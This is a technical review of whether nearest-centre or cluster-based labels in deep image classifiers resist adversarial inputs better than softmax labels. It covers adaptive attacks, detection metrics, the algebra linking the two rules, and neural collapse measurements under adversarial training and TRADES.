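# Cluster-based and softmax classification of adversarial inputs in deep networks

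## Two ways to read a class label from a network

A neural network that classifies images computes a score for each class, and the user takes the class with the highest score as the label. Before it produces these scores, the network computes several long lists of intermediate numbers. Training images of the same class tend to have similar numbers in these lists and so form a cluster, which means the user can also label a new image by finding the cluster nearest to it.

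The two labels matter most when someone has altered the picture to cause an error, often too slightly for a person to notice. If the alteration changes the final scores but leaves the picture near its old cluster, the cluster label can correct the error with little computation, or at least a disagreement between the labels can flag it. Experiments are needed to test whether this happens, and whether it still happens when the attacker knows about the clusters. Much of the difficulty is in setting up those experiments fairly.

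### The two rules

A deep network is a chain of layers. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write it as

$$F(x)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(F_n(\cdots F_2(F_1(x)))\big),$$

where $x$ is the input and each layer typically multiplies what it receives by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector and applies a simple non-linear function. Training sets the weights. The vector of activations that an input produces at layer $l$ is its representation there, written $h_l(x)$ below. Early layers of an image network typically respond to shapes and colours and later ones to parts of objects, as Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, describe.

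The usual label comes from the last hidden representation, $h(x)$. A final linear layer gives each class $c$ a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$z_c = w_c\cdot h(x)+b_c,\qquad p_c=\frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},\qquad \text{softmax label}=\arg\max_c\, p_c .$$

The exponential preserves order, so the class with the largest $p_c$ also has the largest $z_c$. Softmax therefore affects the network's confidence but not the label.

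For the other rule, take the $n_c$ training examples of class $c$, average their representations at layer $l$, and call the result the class centre $\mu_c^l$. The nearest-centre label is then

$$\mu_c^l=\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i\in c} h_l(x_i),\qquad \text{nearest-centre label}=\arg\min_c\,\lVert h_l(x)-\mu_c^l\rVert .$$

*On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares the two rules in this form. The softmax rule gives each input one label, while the nearest-centre rule gives it a label at every layer, and these labels can differ between layers. Training fits $w_c$ and $b_c$ directly to separate the classes, whereas a centre is only an average.

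The softmax label and the nearest-centre label can differ even without an attack, as a made-up example shows. Suppose representations have two coordinates, class A's score is the first coordinate and class B's is the second, and the class centres are (4, 0) for A and (0, 2) for B. An input at (1.7, 1.5) gets the softmax label A, with a probability of about 0.55. But it is 2.75 from A's centre and only 1.77 from B's, so its nearest-centre label is B. The labels can disagree wherever the weights and the centres divide the space differently. This disagreement mostly disappears at the last hidden layer under neural collapse, a late-training state in which each class's representations gather at one point.

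### Variants of the cluster rule

Euclidean distance to a centre, as in the formula above, is the simplest choice. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?*, use cosine similarity instead. They scale each centre to length one and compare only directions, so the length of a representation has no effect. They do this after every residual block (a group of layers with a shortcut around it), which gives each input a sequence of similarities through the network.

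Mahalanobis distance takes into account that a cluster may be wide in one direction and narrow in another. In its squared form it is

$$\big(h_l(x)-\mu_c^l\big)^{\top}\Sigma_l^{-1}\big(h_l(x)-\mu_c^l\big),$$

where the covariance matrix $\Sigma_l$ records the spread. A displacement along a narrow direction counts for more than an equal one along a wide direction. This amounts to fitting a Gaussian bell to each class. The bells usually share one covariance matrix, because, as *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) notes, single classes tend to have too few examples to estimate their own. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) applies the distance layer by layer and combines the layers' scores with a logistic regression. That work is mainly about detection, but the distance also yields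 a label, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes its labels as comparable to softmax labels or better.

A vote of the $k$ nearest training examples does not require a class centre. Papernot and McDaniel search each layer for the training examples whose representations are closest to the input's, then count how many have a label other than the predicted one. A higher count means weaker support for the prediction from the training data. This method can handle a class that forms several separate clumps, even though the class's average might fall in the empty space between them.

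K-means groups the representations without using their classes, and the analyst then matches each group to a class, for instance the one that most of its members belong to. An error can therefore be defined by a change of cluster, without reference to the true class. *Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification with k-means* (2023) does this by defining an attack on such a model as the smallest change that moves an input to a different cluster.

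### Adversarial inputs and the attacks that produce them

An adversarial input is one that somebody has changed, within a stated limit, so that the network mislabels it. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines this formally for a classifier that correctly assigns $x$ to class $c$. An input $x'$ is adversarial when it is a valid image, the classifier does not assign it to $c$, and $d(x,x')\le\epsilon$ for a chosen distance $d$ and limit $\epsilon$. Without the limit, replacing a picture of a cat with one of a dog would count as an attack.

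Most experiments measure the change to an image in one of three ways. The $\ell_0$ distance counts the altered pixels, $\ell_2$ is the Euclidean distance over the whole image, and $\ell_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value. An 8-bit image stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers rescale these values to run from 0 to 1, so the smallest step the file can record is 1/255. An $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255 lets the attacker move every value by up to eight steps, so a red value of 120 can end anywhere from 112 to 128. An $\ell_2$ limit of 8/255 would be far tighter, because it caps the combined change to the whole image.

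Attackers with full access to a network use its gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the input raises the loss (a measure of the network's error) fastest. Four attacks recur throughout the literature:

- FGSM, the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, moves every pixel value once by $\epsilon$, up or down according to the sign of the gradient.
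- PGD, projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps and after each one pulls the image back inside the limit. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed it as the strongest attack that relies on gradients alone.
- Carlini-Wagner attacks look for the smallest change that causes the error, where PGD looks for the largest loss within a fixed limit.
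- AutoAttack, from Croce and Hein, runs two self-tuning versions of PGD together with two other attacks, FAB and Square Attack; Square Attack works without gradients.

Croce and Hein offer AutoAttack as a minimum test. They ran it on more than 50 published classifiers and got a lower accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but two cases. For 13 of the models, the accuracy was more than ten percentage points lower. Accuracy under attack is therefore only an upper bound on true robustness, because a better attack may lower it.

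Adversarial training is the standard defence. At each step, an attack raises the loss on the current examples, and the training algorithm then adjusts the weights to lower it.

### Softmax-only and adaptive attacks

All four attacks work by increasing a quantity, which by default is computed from the network's final scores. They are softmax-only attacks when run this way against a system that also uses clusters. Sun and colleagues, for example, use Auto-PGD, a component of AutoAttack, to increase the network's own loss without using the class centres, and then measure where the resulting images lie relative to those centres.

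Comparing the two labels on existing adversarial inputs is a reasonable way to study what those inputs do inside a network. It can show at which layer they leave their own class and how close they come to another. But it is weak evidence for a defence, because the attack was built to defeat the softmax label and not the cluster label. If the cluster label does better, the difference may only reflect which label the attack targeted.

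An adaptive attack removes that advantage. The attacker knows the whole defence and designs the attack around it. Against the nearest-centre rule this takes little ingenuity. For an input of true class $y$, the attacker can use PGD to push up

$$\lVert h_l(x')-\mu_y^l\rVert-\min_{c\ne y}\lVert h_l(x')-\mu_c^l\rVert ,$$

which is positive exactly when some wrong centre is nearer than the right one. Another method is to pick an ordinary picture of a different class and alter the input until its representation at some inner layer matches that picture's. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, found this effective against many defences that try to detect adversarial inputs, and it is easy to see why: the altered input sits where an honest member of the wrong class would sit.

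Only adaptive attacks test whether anyone can rely on the cluster rule against an opponent. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argues that evaluators should assume an attacker with complete knowledge of the defence, and calls tests against non-adaptive attacks "of very limited utility". Evaluations described as adaptive can still be inadequate. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen published defences, almost all of which had come with adaptive evaluations, and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one.

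### Replacing the label, flagging the input, shaping the network

Papers use clusters for three different jobs, and a good result in one does not carry over to the others.

A cluster rule can replace the softmax label. The system outputs the class of the nearest cluster in one layer, or the class chosen by a vote across several layers, and is scored on whether that class is correct.

A cluster-based method can also flag an input as adversarial. Sun and colleagues average the input's similarity to each class over the layers and flag the input if the highest average falls below a threshold. Other detectors flag an input when its neighbours' labels conflict with the softmax label. A flag can be correct even when every available label is wrong, but it does not identify what the picture shows.

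The clusters can also be a training target. Hess, Duivesteijn and Mocanu (2020), in *Softmax-based Classification is k-means Clustering*, take a trained network, compute the class means, and adjust the weights so that training examples move closer to their class mean. This produces a different network, so any robustness it has is weak evidence about the clusters that ordinary training produces.

Systems often combine the two methods, which makes their accuracy figures harder to interpret. Sun and colleagues first use a threshold to flag inputs, then relabel only the flagged ones by a vote of the middle layers. The other inputs keep their softmax labels. The system's overall accuracy therefore reflects errors from both the detector and the vote.

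### Measures

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a rule labels correctly. Adversarial accuracy is the same share for attacked inputs, and it is hard to interpret unless the attack, perturbation size, dataset and network are stated.

In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) trained 48 small networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Most of the networks were trained against one of three single-step attacks. At the same nominal $\epsilon$, an undefended network lost 23.2 percentage points of accuracy to FGSM but only 5.5 to a variant that moves just the most sensitive pixel by the full amount. Networks trained and tested against this weaker variant looked the most robust of all, yet attacks moved their representations further than those of the other defended networks. Ismalej and colleagues conclude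 that accuracy and stability of representations can rank defences in opposite orders, but the difference in attack strength probably explains much of this. Under FGSM at the largest attack size, the networks trained on the variant lost 72.1 points while the FGSM-trained ones lost 32.6, and the representations of the networks trained on the variant also moved further.

Su and colleagues record how often the nearest-centre label is correct and, separately, how often it matches the network's softmax label. A high match rate is reassuring on clean inputs, but on adversarial inputs that the network's softmax label already gets wrong, a match means the nearest-centre label is wrong too.

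Evaluating a detector takes two figures, because either is trivial to perfect at the expense of the other. The detection rate is the share of adversarial inputs that the detector flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of unaltered inputs that it flags by mistake. Sun and colleagues report a detection rate of 80.28% against a softmax-only attack of size 8/255, using ResNet-20, a small image network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Their system's accuracy on unaltered images was 82.77%, compared with 92.03% for the softmax label alone. Only flagged inputs get a new label, so the false alarm rate must have been at least 9.26%.

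With a false alarm rate of that order, false alarms far outnumber detected attacks when attacks are rare. If one input in a thousand is adversarial, a detector with these two rates would catch about 80 of the 100 attacks among 100,000 inputs and raise more than 9,000 false alarms.

The ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate for all thresholds, and Carlini and colleagues recommend it for any defence that can reject inputs. AUROC, the area under that curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial input gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Because AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones nobody would use in practice, a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 can still miss most attacks at a false alarm rate of 1%.

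## Mathematical results on when the two labels agree

Softmax classification multiplies a representation by weights, while cluster-based classification measures its distance to the class centres. At the last hidden layer, both divide the space along flat boundaries, so the two labels can differ only because the boundaries are in different places.

### The nearest-centre rule is linear

Take a representation $h$ and a class centre $\mu_c$ at the same layer, and expand the squared distance:

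$$\lVert h-\mu_c\rVert^2=\lVert h\rVert^2-2\,\mu_c\cdot h+\lVert\mu_c\rVert^2 .$$

The first term is the same for every class, so it has no effect on which centre is nearest. Dropping it and multiplying the rest by $-\tfrac12$ gives each class the score

$$\mu_c\cdot h-\tfrac12\lVert\mu_c\rVert^2 ,$$

and the nearest centre belongs to the class with the highest score. This is a logit with $\mu_c$ as the weight vector and $-\tfrac12\lVert\mu_c\rVert^2$ as the bias. Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, use twice this score in networks that learn new classes from a handful of examples. Euclidean distance worked well for them even though it amounts to a linear model. Their guess is that the layers below can learn all the non-linearity the task needs.

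A softmax layer with these weights and biases would therefore reproduce the nearest-centre labels exactly. Both rules separate two classes with a flat boundary. The nearest-centre boundary always runs halfway between the two centres, at right angles to the line joining them, but the boundary that training finds for the softmax layer can be tilted or shifted from that position.

Some other cluster rules are also linear. With Mahalanobis distance and one shared covariance matrix, the term $h^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}h$ is again the same for every class and drops out. Cosine similarity ranks the classes by $\mu_c\cdot h/\lVert\mu_c\rVert$, with no bias term. But separate covariance matrices for each class produce curved boundaries, and a nearest-neighbour vote produces boundaries made of many flat pieces.

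The same algebra applies at an earlier layer, where the nearest-centre score is linear in that layer's representation. But several non-linear layers separate that representation from the softmax label, so the algebra gives no reason to expect the two labels to match.

### A softmax layer as a nearest-point rule

The converse takes slightly more work. Given a softmax layer with weights $w_c$ and biases $b_c$ for $C$ classes, we want points $z_c$ such that the nearest point always gives the softmax label. Try $z_c=w_c+v$, with the same shift $v$ for every class. By the identity above, the score of $z_c$ is

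$$z_c\cdot h-\tfrac12\lVert z_c\rVert^2=w_c\cdot h+v\cdot h-\tfrac12\lVert w_c+v\rVert^2 .$$

The term $v\cdot h$ is common to all classes. The ranking therefore matches the logits if $b_c+\tfrac12\lVert w_c+v\rVert^2$ has the same value for every class, which means

$$(w_c-w_1)\cdot v=\tfrac12\big(\lVert w_1\rVert^2-\lVert w_c\rVert^2\big)+b_1-b_c\qquad (c=2,\dots,C).$$

These are $C-1$ linear equations for $v$. They have a solution whenever the differences $w_c-w_1$ are linearly independent, and the differences are independent if the class weights are.

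Hess and colleagues prove the case without biases, where the condition says that all the $z_c$ lie at the same distance from the origin. (An extra coordinate fixed at 1 can absorb the biases.) Their theorem assumes only that the representation has at least $C-1$ coordinates, which is not quite enough. The three weights $(-1,0)$, $(0,0)$ and $(1,0)$ meet that requirement, but the middle class never has the single largest logit. A nearest-point rule with three distinct points always gives each class some region, because each point is the nearest one to its own surroundings. The printed equation for $v$ also has an easily corrected sign error. In practice the gap in the theorem rarely matters for small problems, because ten weight vectors with 512 coordinates each will almost always be independent. The weight vectors of a network with 1,000 classes and 512 coordinates cannot be.

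The title of the paper claims more than the theorem proves. K-means alternates between assigning each example to the nearest centre and moving each centre to the mean of the examples assigned to it. The theorem covers only the assignment step. The points $z_c$ come from the weights, and the proof does not require them to be class means. The softmax label is the class whose $z_c$ is nearest, and the nearest-centre label is the class whose $\mu_c$ is nearest, so the two labels can differ.

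The $z_c$ are not unique. With ten classes and 512 coordinates, nine equations constrain $v$, leaving 503 independent directions in which it can move. Moving $v$ in any of these directions shifts all ten points together and changes no label. The distance from a representation to its nearest $z_c$ can therefore be almost anything, whereas the training data determine its distance to a class mean.

### A worked example in two dimensions

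Suppose class A has weights $(2,0)$ and centre $(4,1)$, and class B has weights $(0,1)$ and centre $(1,4)$, with no biases. Both rules label both centres correctly.

A representation at $(2,3)$ has logits of 4 for A and 3 for B, so its softmax label is A, with probability 0.73. It is 2.83 from A's centre and 1.41 from B's, so its nearest-centre label is B.

The softmax boundary is the line $h_2=2h_1$. The two centres are equally far from the origin, so the nearest-centre boundary is the line $h_2=h_1$. Where both coordinates are positive, the labels disagree only in the wedge between these lines. One valid shift is $v=(0,\,1.5)$, which gives $z_A=(2,\,1.5)$ and $z_B=(0,\,2.5)$. The point $(2,3)$ is 1.5 from $z_A$ and 2.06 from $z_B$, so it is nearer to $z_A$, which matches its softmax label. Another valid shift, $(10,\,21.5)$, puts both $z_A$ and $z_B$ more than 20 units from $(2,3)$ and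 still gives the same labels everywhere.

Switching from softmax to the nearest-centre rule helps against an attack that ends inside the wedge. Suppose an attacker starts at B's centre and wants the softmax label A. The attacker needs to move the representation by only 0.89, to about $(1.8,\,3.6)$, to reach the softmax boundary. If the attacker stops just past it, the nearest-centre label is still B, which is correct. Once the total movement exceeds 2.12, both labels can be wrong. A Carlini-Wagner attack seeks the smallest successful change, so it will tend to stop inside the wedge, while PGD may go straight through. The nearest-centre rule can therefore look better or worse depending on which softmax-only attack a paper uses.

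The order is reversed for changes that start from A's centre. The nearest-centre boundary is 2.12 away and the softmax boundary is 3.13 away, so any change that switches the softmax label to B also switches the nearest-centre label to B. Moving the boundary to the midpoint enlarges class B's region and shrinks class A's.

### Confident predictions far from a centre

The point $(12,2)$ has logits 24 and 2, so its softmax probability of A is within one billionth of 1. Its nearest-centre label is also A. But the point is 8.06 from A's centre, almost twice the distance of 4.24 between the two centres, and a person comparing it with the training data might call it an outlier.

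Hess and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the softmax regions. Without biases, multiplying a representation by a positive number multiplies every logit by that number and leaves the label unchanged. Each class therefore occupies a cone with its tip at the origin. Moving outwards inside the cone raises the confidence towards 1, even if no training example lies nearby. In their account, a small change to an image pushes its representation from one cone into another, where softmax assigns high confidence even though the representation is far from the class centre.

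They support the account with a bound. Let $L$ be a Lipschitz constant of the layers below, meaning that two inputs a distance $r$ apart have representations at most $Lr$ apart. If a change $\Delta$ moves an input from class $k$ to class $l$, then

$$\lVert\Delta\rVert\ \ge\ \frac{\lVert z_l-z_k\rVert-\lVert h(x+\Delta)-z_l\rVert-\lVert h(x)-z_k\rVert}{L}.$$

A small change can therefore succeed only if $L$ is large, the points $z_c$ are close together, or the representation is far from its point before or after the attack. The bound is correct, but it follows from the triangle inequality alone and holds whether or not the label changes. Computing it requires the representation of the attacked input, so it cannot certify an input in advance. Because one may shift the $z_c$ freely, a poor choice makes the right-hand side negative, and the bound then rules out nothing.

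*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) gives firmer support to the complaint about confidence. Its result applies to networks whose units output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and in each region its logits are linear functions plus a constant. As an input is scaled up without limit, it eventually stays in one region. Each logit then changes at a constant rate, and the probability of the class whose logit grows fastest tends to 1. This happens in almost every direction, provided that no two classes have identical linear parts in the same region.

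Pixel values must lie between 0 and 1, so images cannot be scaled indefinitely, and Hein and colleagues say that their theorem therefore does not directly apply to them. It applies even less to a change of 8/255. The result shows that softmax confidence is a poor measure of familiarity, but it does not explain why small attacks succeed.

Measuring distance does not fix the problem if a softmax then normalises the distances. At $(12,2)$ the squared distances to the centres are 65 and 125. A softmax over their negatives, as in prototypical networks, gives A a probability of $1/(1+e^{-60})$, which is even closer to 1 than before. The shared term $\lVert h\rVert^2$ cancels, so the probabilities no longer show that the point is far from both centres. Hein and colleagues prove that if each class score is instead a weighted sum of bell curves centred on the training examples, all the scores approach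 zero far from the data and softmax gives every class roughly the same probability. Another remedy, from *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023), adds an extra output class whose score outgrows the others far from the data.

### The Gauss network

Hess and colleagues replace softmax with a score that keeps the distance. Their Gauss confidence for class $c$ is

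$$\kappa_c(x)=\exp\big(-\lVert h(x)-\mu_c\rVert^2\big),$$

with no normalisation across classes. For the point $(2,3)$ it gives B about 0.14 and A about 0.0003. For $(12,2)$ both values are practically zero. The centres here are real class means. Hess and colleagues avoid the points $z_c$ because these may have negative coordinates, which many networks' representations never have. They use this score with the network they retrained to tighten its clusters, which they call a Gauss network.

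On CIFAR-10 they tried two architectures, VGG16 and ResNet-18, with three runs of each. Their attack changes a single pixel (an $\ell_0$ size of 1), and they ran it on 500 test images:

| Network | Clean accuracy, ordinary | Clean accuracy, Gauss | One-pixel attack succeeds, ordinary | One-pixel attack succeeds, Gauss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 92.5–93.0% | 92.7–93.1% | 44–52% | 13–18% |
| ResNet-18 | 94.4–95.0% | 94.2–94.8% | 33–34% | 5–7% |

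On MNIST, where one-pixel attacks have much less effect, the experiments used FGSM with increasingly large perturbations. Every network eventually failed badly, but the Gauss network's accuracy fell more slowly.

The drop in one-pixel errors is large and appears in all six runs, but its cause is hard to determine. Hess and colleagues treat an input as an outlier if its highest Gauss confidence is below 0.1, and an attack that produces an outlier seems not to count as a success. This threshold never rejects an input to an ordinary network, because with ten classes the largest softmax probability is always at least 0.1. They point out that most successful attacks on the ordinary networks had softmax confidence above 0.5, so a modestly higher threshold would not have rejected most of them. This is a fair point, but the results do not separate the images that kept the right label from those that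 the Gauss network rejected.

The study by Hess and colleagues, which the University of Twente lists as a working paper, also uses weak attacks. It tests a one-pixel attack and a single-step gradient attack, but not PGD or any other iterative gradient attack. The Gauss confidence is almost flat far from the centres, so its gradient there is close to zero, and that alone may stall a gradient attack. The comparison changes the training and the classification rule together, so it cannot separate their effects. None of this affects the algebra, but the robustness figures need a stronger test.

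### Neural collapse

For an arbitrary softmax layer, the points $z_c$ and the class means need not coincide, but long training often brings them together. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) kept training image networks after they had labelled essentially every training example correctly, while the loss continued to fall. The activations in the last hidden layer moved towards the same simple arrangement across three families of network and seven datasets, which the paper calls neural collapse.

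Let $\mu_G$ be the average of the class centres. Neural collapse has four parts, written here for classes of equal size, with arrows for convergence as training goes on:

1. Variability collapse. Every training example's representation approaches its class centre:
$$h(x_i)\to\mu_c\quad\text{for each training example } i \text{ of class } c.$$

2. Equal spacing. Seen from $\mu_G$, the centres become equally long and equally far apart in angle:
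$$\lVert\mu_c-\mu_G\rVert-\lVert\mu_{c'}-\mu_G\rVert\to 0,\qquad \cos(\mu_c-\mu_G,\ \mu_{c'}-\mu_G)\to-\frac{1}{C-1}\quad(c\neq c').$$

3. Self-duality. Each weight vector comes to point in the same direction as its centred class mean:
$$\frac{w_c}{\lVert w_c\rVert}-\frac{\mu_c-\mu_G}{\lVert\mu_c-\mu_G\rVert}\to 0 .$$

4. Agreement of the rules. The softmax label becomes the nearest-centre label:
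$$\arg\max_c\,(w_c\cdot h+b_c)\ \to\ \arg\min_c\,\lVert h-\mu_c\rVert .$$

The angle in the second part is the widest possible between $C$ equally spaced directions. Two centres are opposite each other, three form an equilateral triangle, and ten are about 96 degrees apart. Before this result was widely known, Hess and colleagues assumed that centres at equal distance from the origin are furthest apart at 90 degrees, which is slightly too low.

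The fourth part follows from the others by the same expansion as before, this time measured from $\mu_G$:

$$\lVert h-\mu_c\rVert^2=\lVert h-\mu_G\rVert^2-2(\mu_c-\mu_G)\cdot(h-\mu_G)+\lVert\mu_c-\mu_G\rVert^2 .$$

The first term is the same for all classes, and under equal spacing so is the last. The nearest centre is therefore that of the class with the largest $(\mu_c-\mu_G)\cdot(h-\mu_G)$. If the weights are $\alpha(\mu_c-\mu_G)$ for a single positive $\alpha$, and the biases correct for subtracting $\mu_G$ from $h$, the logits rank the classes in the same order. Papyan and colleagues derive suitable weights and biases for a squared-error loss, and give a parallel theorem for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. In both theorems, the first two parts of collapse are assumptions and the last two follow from them. Neither theorem shows that training must reach collapse, and the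 evidence that it does comes from measurements.

*Neural Networks Classify Through the Class-Wise Means of Their Representations* reaches a similar conclusion about the weights by analyzing the softmax layer in networks with specific activation functions. *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (2026) still uses the same four-part definition of neural collapse, and relies on the third part to substitute the weight vectors for the class means.

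The proof places no condition on $h$, so under exact collapse the two labels are equal whether $h$ comes from a training, test or attacked image. The wedge in the worked example disappears. An attack that changes the softmax label of a fully collapsed network therefore also changes the nearest-centre label at the last layer, even if it was not designed to. Replacing only the final rule gives no protection in this case, and comparing the two labels cannot reveal the attack. A distance threshold could still detect a representation unusually far from all the centres, but it would miss attacks like those Su and colleagues observed, which move the representation close to the wrong centre.

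Papyan and colleagues list better robustness among the benefits of collapse. They tested it on 100 test images for each network and dataset, using DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that alters the softmax label. From the first epoch (pass through the training data) with no training errors to the last, the size of that change grew by a median of 0.025 times the length of the image vector. The mean increase was 0.245, so a few combinations of network and dataset must have gained far more than the rest. The experiment compares earlier and later stages of the same training run, not the two rules, and the gain could come from longer training rather than collapse.

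### How far collapse extends to new inputs

Real training only approaches exact collapse. *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (2022) therefore treats it as an idealisation and describes the trained network's rule as "similar to" the nearest-centre rule. Collapse also occurs mainly on the training data.

Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) measured collapse in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* by dividing the average squared distance of representations from their class mean by the average squared distance of the class means from their common centre. A ratio near zero means collapse. They trained several architectures on five image datasets until the training loss was close to zero. The ratio usually fell towards zero on training images, although it stayed noticeably higher in some cases, such as VGG on CIFAR-10. It never became negligible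 on test images.

They also argue that one should not expect test inputs to collapse onto the class centres. If every test input landed exactly on the centre of its correct class, one could get a perfect classifier from a network trained on ten examples. A weaker version of collapse lets test inputs land on any class centre, right or wrong. That is logically possible, but the network would have to map a continuous range of images to a handful of points, and test images did not collapse in this sense either.

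Papyan and colleagues found that the share of test images on which the two labels disagree tended towards zero during training, with class centres taken from the training images. Agreement depends on where the two rules' boundaries lie, which the weights and training centres fix. When these boundaries are nearly identical, test representations can scatter widely around their centres without many of them falling into the thin gap between the boundaries. Poor collapse on test data therefore doesn't indicate that the nearest-centre rule adds independent information at the last layer.

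The two labels should disagree more often in networks that do not reach collapse. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) lists conditions for collapse, including that very similar representations belong to the same class and that training continues past zero error towards zero loss. Hui and colleagues point out that models trained for less than one pass over a very large dataset never reach that stage. In their experiments with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, increasing the training set from 12,500 to 50,000 images left the training representations less collapsed at the end of training but made the test representations more tightly clustered.

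The two labels can differ most when the clusters are taken from earlier layers. In a preliminary experiment, Hui and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers on 1,000 MNIST images. The last hidden layer collapsed first and furthest, the middle one later and less, and the first one least. The proof that the two labels are identical does not cover the earlier layers, because the softmax weights act only on the last hidden layer.

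## Measurements of clean and attacked inputs at each layer

The proof that the two labels agree covers only the last hidden layer under exact collapse. For real networks and their earlier layers, we have to run attacked images through the network and measure where their representations go. Su and colleagues published the most thorough measurements in a paper they posted in November 2023 and revised a year later.

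### Networks, attack and control

Su and colleagues trained two convolutional networks, VGG11 and a version of ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes. They ran each training three times for 400 epochs, long after the networks had stopped making errors on the training images. Their main attack was softmax-only PGD with ten steps of 2/255 and an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255, which cut the accuracy of the ordinarily trained networks to zero.

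PGD broke up the clusters, but random noise added to the images as a control left them almost exactly as they were. The noise had a standard deviation of 8/255 at each pixel value, while PGD cannot move any value by more than 8/255, so the noise was typically at least as large as the attack in Euclidean length. Whether a change disturbs the clusters therefore depends far more on its direction than on its size.

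Both measures, the match rate between the two labels and the accuracy of the nearest-centre label, use centres computed from clean training images. According to one caption in the paper, the two curves overlap on attacked training images. That makes sense for an adversarially trained network that labels all those images correctly. But if the attack fools an ordinary network every time, the nearest-centre label is wrong whenever it matches the network's label, so the caption presumably describes only the adversarially trained networks.

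### Movement to another cluster in the last layer

Su and colleagues first grouped the attacked images by their true class. These groups had no recognisable structure in the last hidden layer, as expected if some attacked cat images end up among the dogs and others among the frogs.

They then grouped the same images by the wrong label the network now gave them, and the structure partly reappeared. The average representation of the images mislabelled as dogs pointed in nearly the same direction as the centre of the real dogs. The angular deviations were small compared with the 96 degrees between two CIFAR-10 centres. The paper's reference value for these deviations is 0.2 radians, or 11 degrees. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-100.

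The attacked representations align with another class, although untargeted PGD does not require this. The attack only increases the loss for the true class, which it could also do by pushing the representation into an empty region between clusters.

An untargeted attack also produces groups of very unequal size, which makes the collapse measures hard to interpret. Su and colleagues therefore used a targeted attack that pushed every image of class 1 towards class 2, every image of class 2 towards class 3, and so on, with the last class pushed towards class 1. Every attack succeeded. The group averages were again equally spaced in angle and close in direction to the clean centres.

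The experiments found close agreement in the direction of group averages, which is a weaker result than the paper's introduction suggests when it describes attacked points as landing almost exactly on the target class's centre. The lengths of those averages varied between classes on CIFAR-10, and the individual representations did not gather at a point as the clean training images did. An attacked image can therefore have a nearly normal cosine similarity to the wrong centre and still lie at an unusual Euclidean distance from it. Clean test images also scatter around their centres, so even that distance may not reveal the attack.

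Attacked inputs tend to move to a wrong class that was already nearby. *MadNet* (Rozenberg, Elidan and El-Yaniv, 2019) measured the distances between class centres in a ResNet-56 trained on CIFAR-10, then ran an untargeted Carlini-Wagner attack. Most trucks were then classified as automobiles and most dogs as cats, in both cases the class with the nearest centre. The paper adds that Euclidean distance only partly predicts the new label, because the attack follows the gradient rather than the straight line between centres. *Examining the Proximity of Adversarial Examples to Class Manifolds in Deep Networks* (Pócoš, Bečková and Farkaš, 2022) found that, before an attack, MNIST images were on average closer to the class they would later be mistaken for than to the other wrong classes.

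### What adversarial training and TRADES do to the clusters

Su and colleagues repeated the measurements on networks adversarially trained with PGD at the same 8/255 limit. Training continued until the networks labelled every training image correctly, clean or attacked. Clean and attacked images then both formed equally spaced clusters in the last hidden layer, and the two sets of centres coincided. The attacked images were more spread out around the shared centres than the clean ones.

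The angle between the two sets of centres grew at first during training and then shrank. Su and colleagues explain that a network early in training has barely formed clusters, so an attack has little to move images away from. As clean accuracy rises, attacks begin to pull images out of the new clusters, and further training brings them back.

The nearest-centre rule in the last layer of such a network resists attacks computed against the network only because its labels match the softmax labels, so it adds no robustness beyond the network's own.

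The result also holds mainly for training images. Su and colleagues found that robustly trained networks collapse even less than ordinary ones on test images. The robustly trained networks classified fewer than 40% of attacked test images correctly, and the attacked images no longer formed equally spaced clusters. The long training that produces collapse also makes the network overfit to the attacks on its training set.

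TRADES, a training method from 2019, gives a different result. Its loss adds a penalty to the usual cross-entropy loss on the clean image:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{CE}}\big(F(x),y\big)+\beta\,\mathcal L_{\text{KL}}\big(F(x),F(x')\big).$$

The second term measures how much the network's softmax output on the altered image $x'$ differs from its output on the clean image $x$. A PGD attack produces $x'$ by altering $x$ to make that difference as large as possible. Su and colleagues set $\beta=6$ and trained until both terms were close to zero, so the networks fitted their training data as well as the adversarially trained ones did. Collapse still did not occur, and the spread within classes, relative to the distance between them, was about ten times as large as after adversarial training, for both clean and attacked images.

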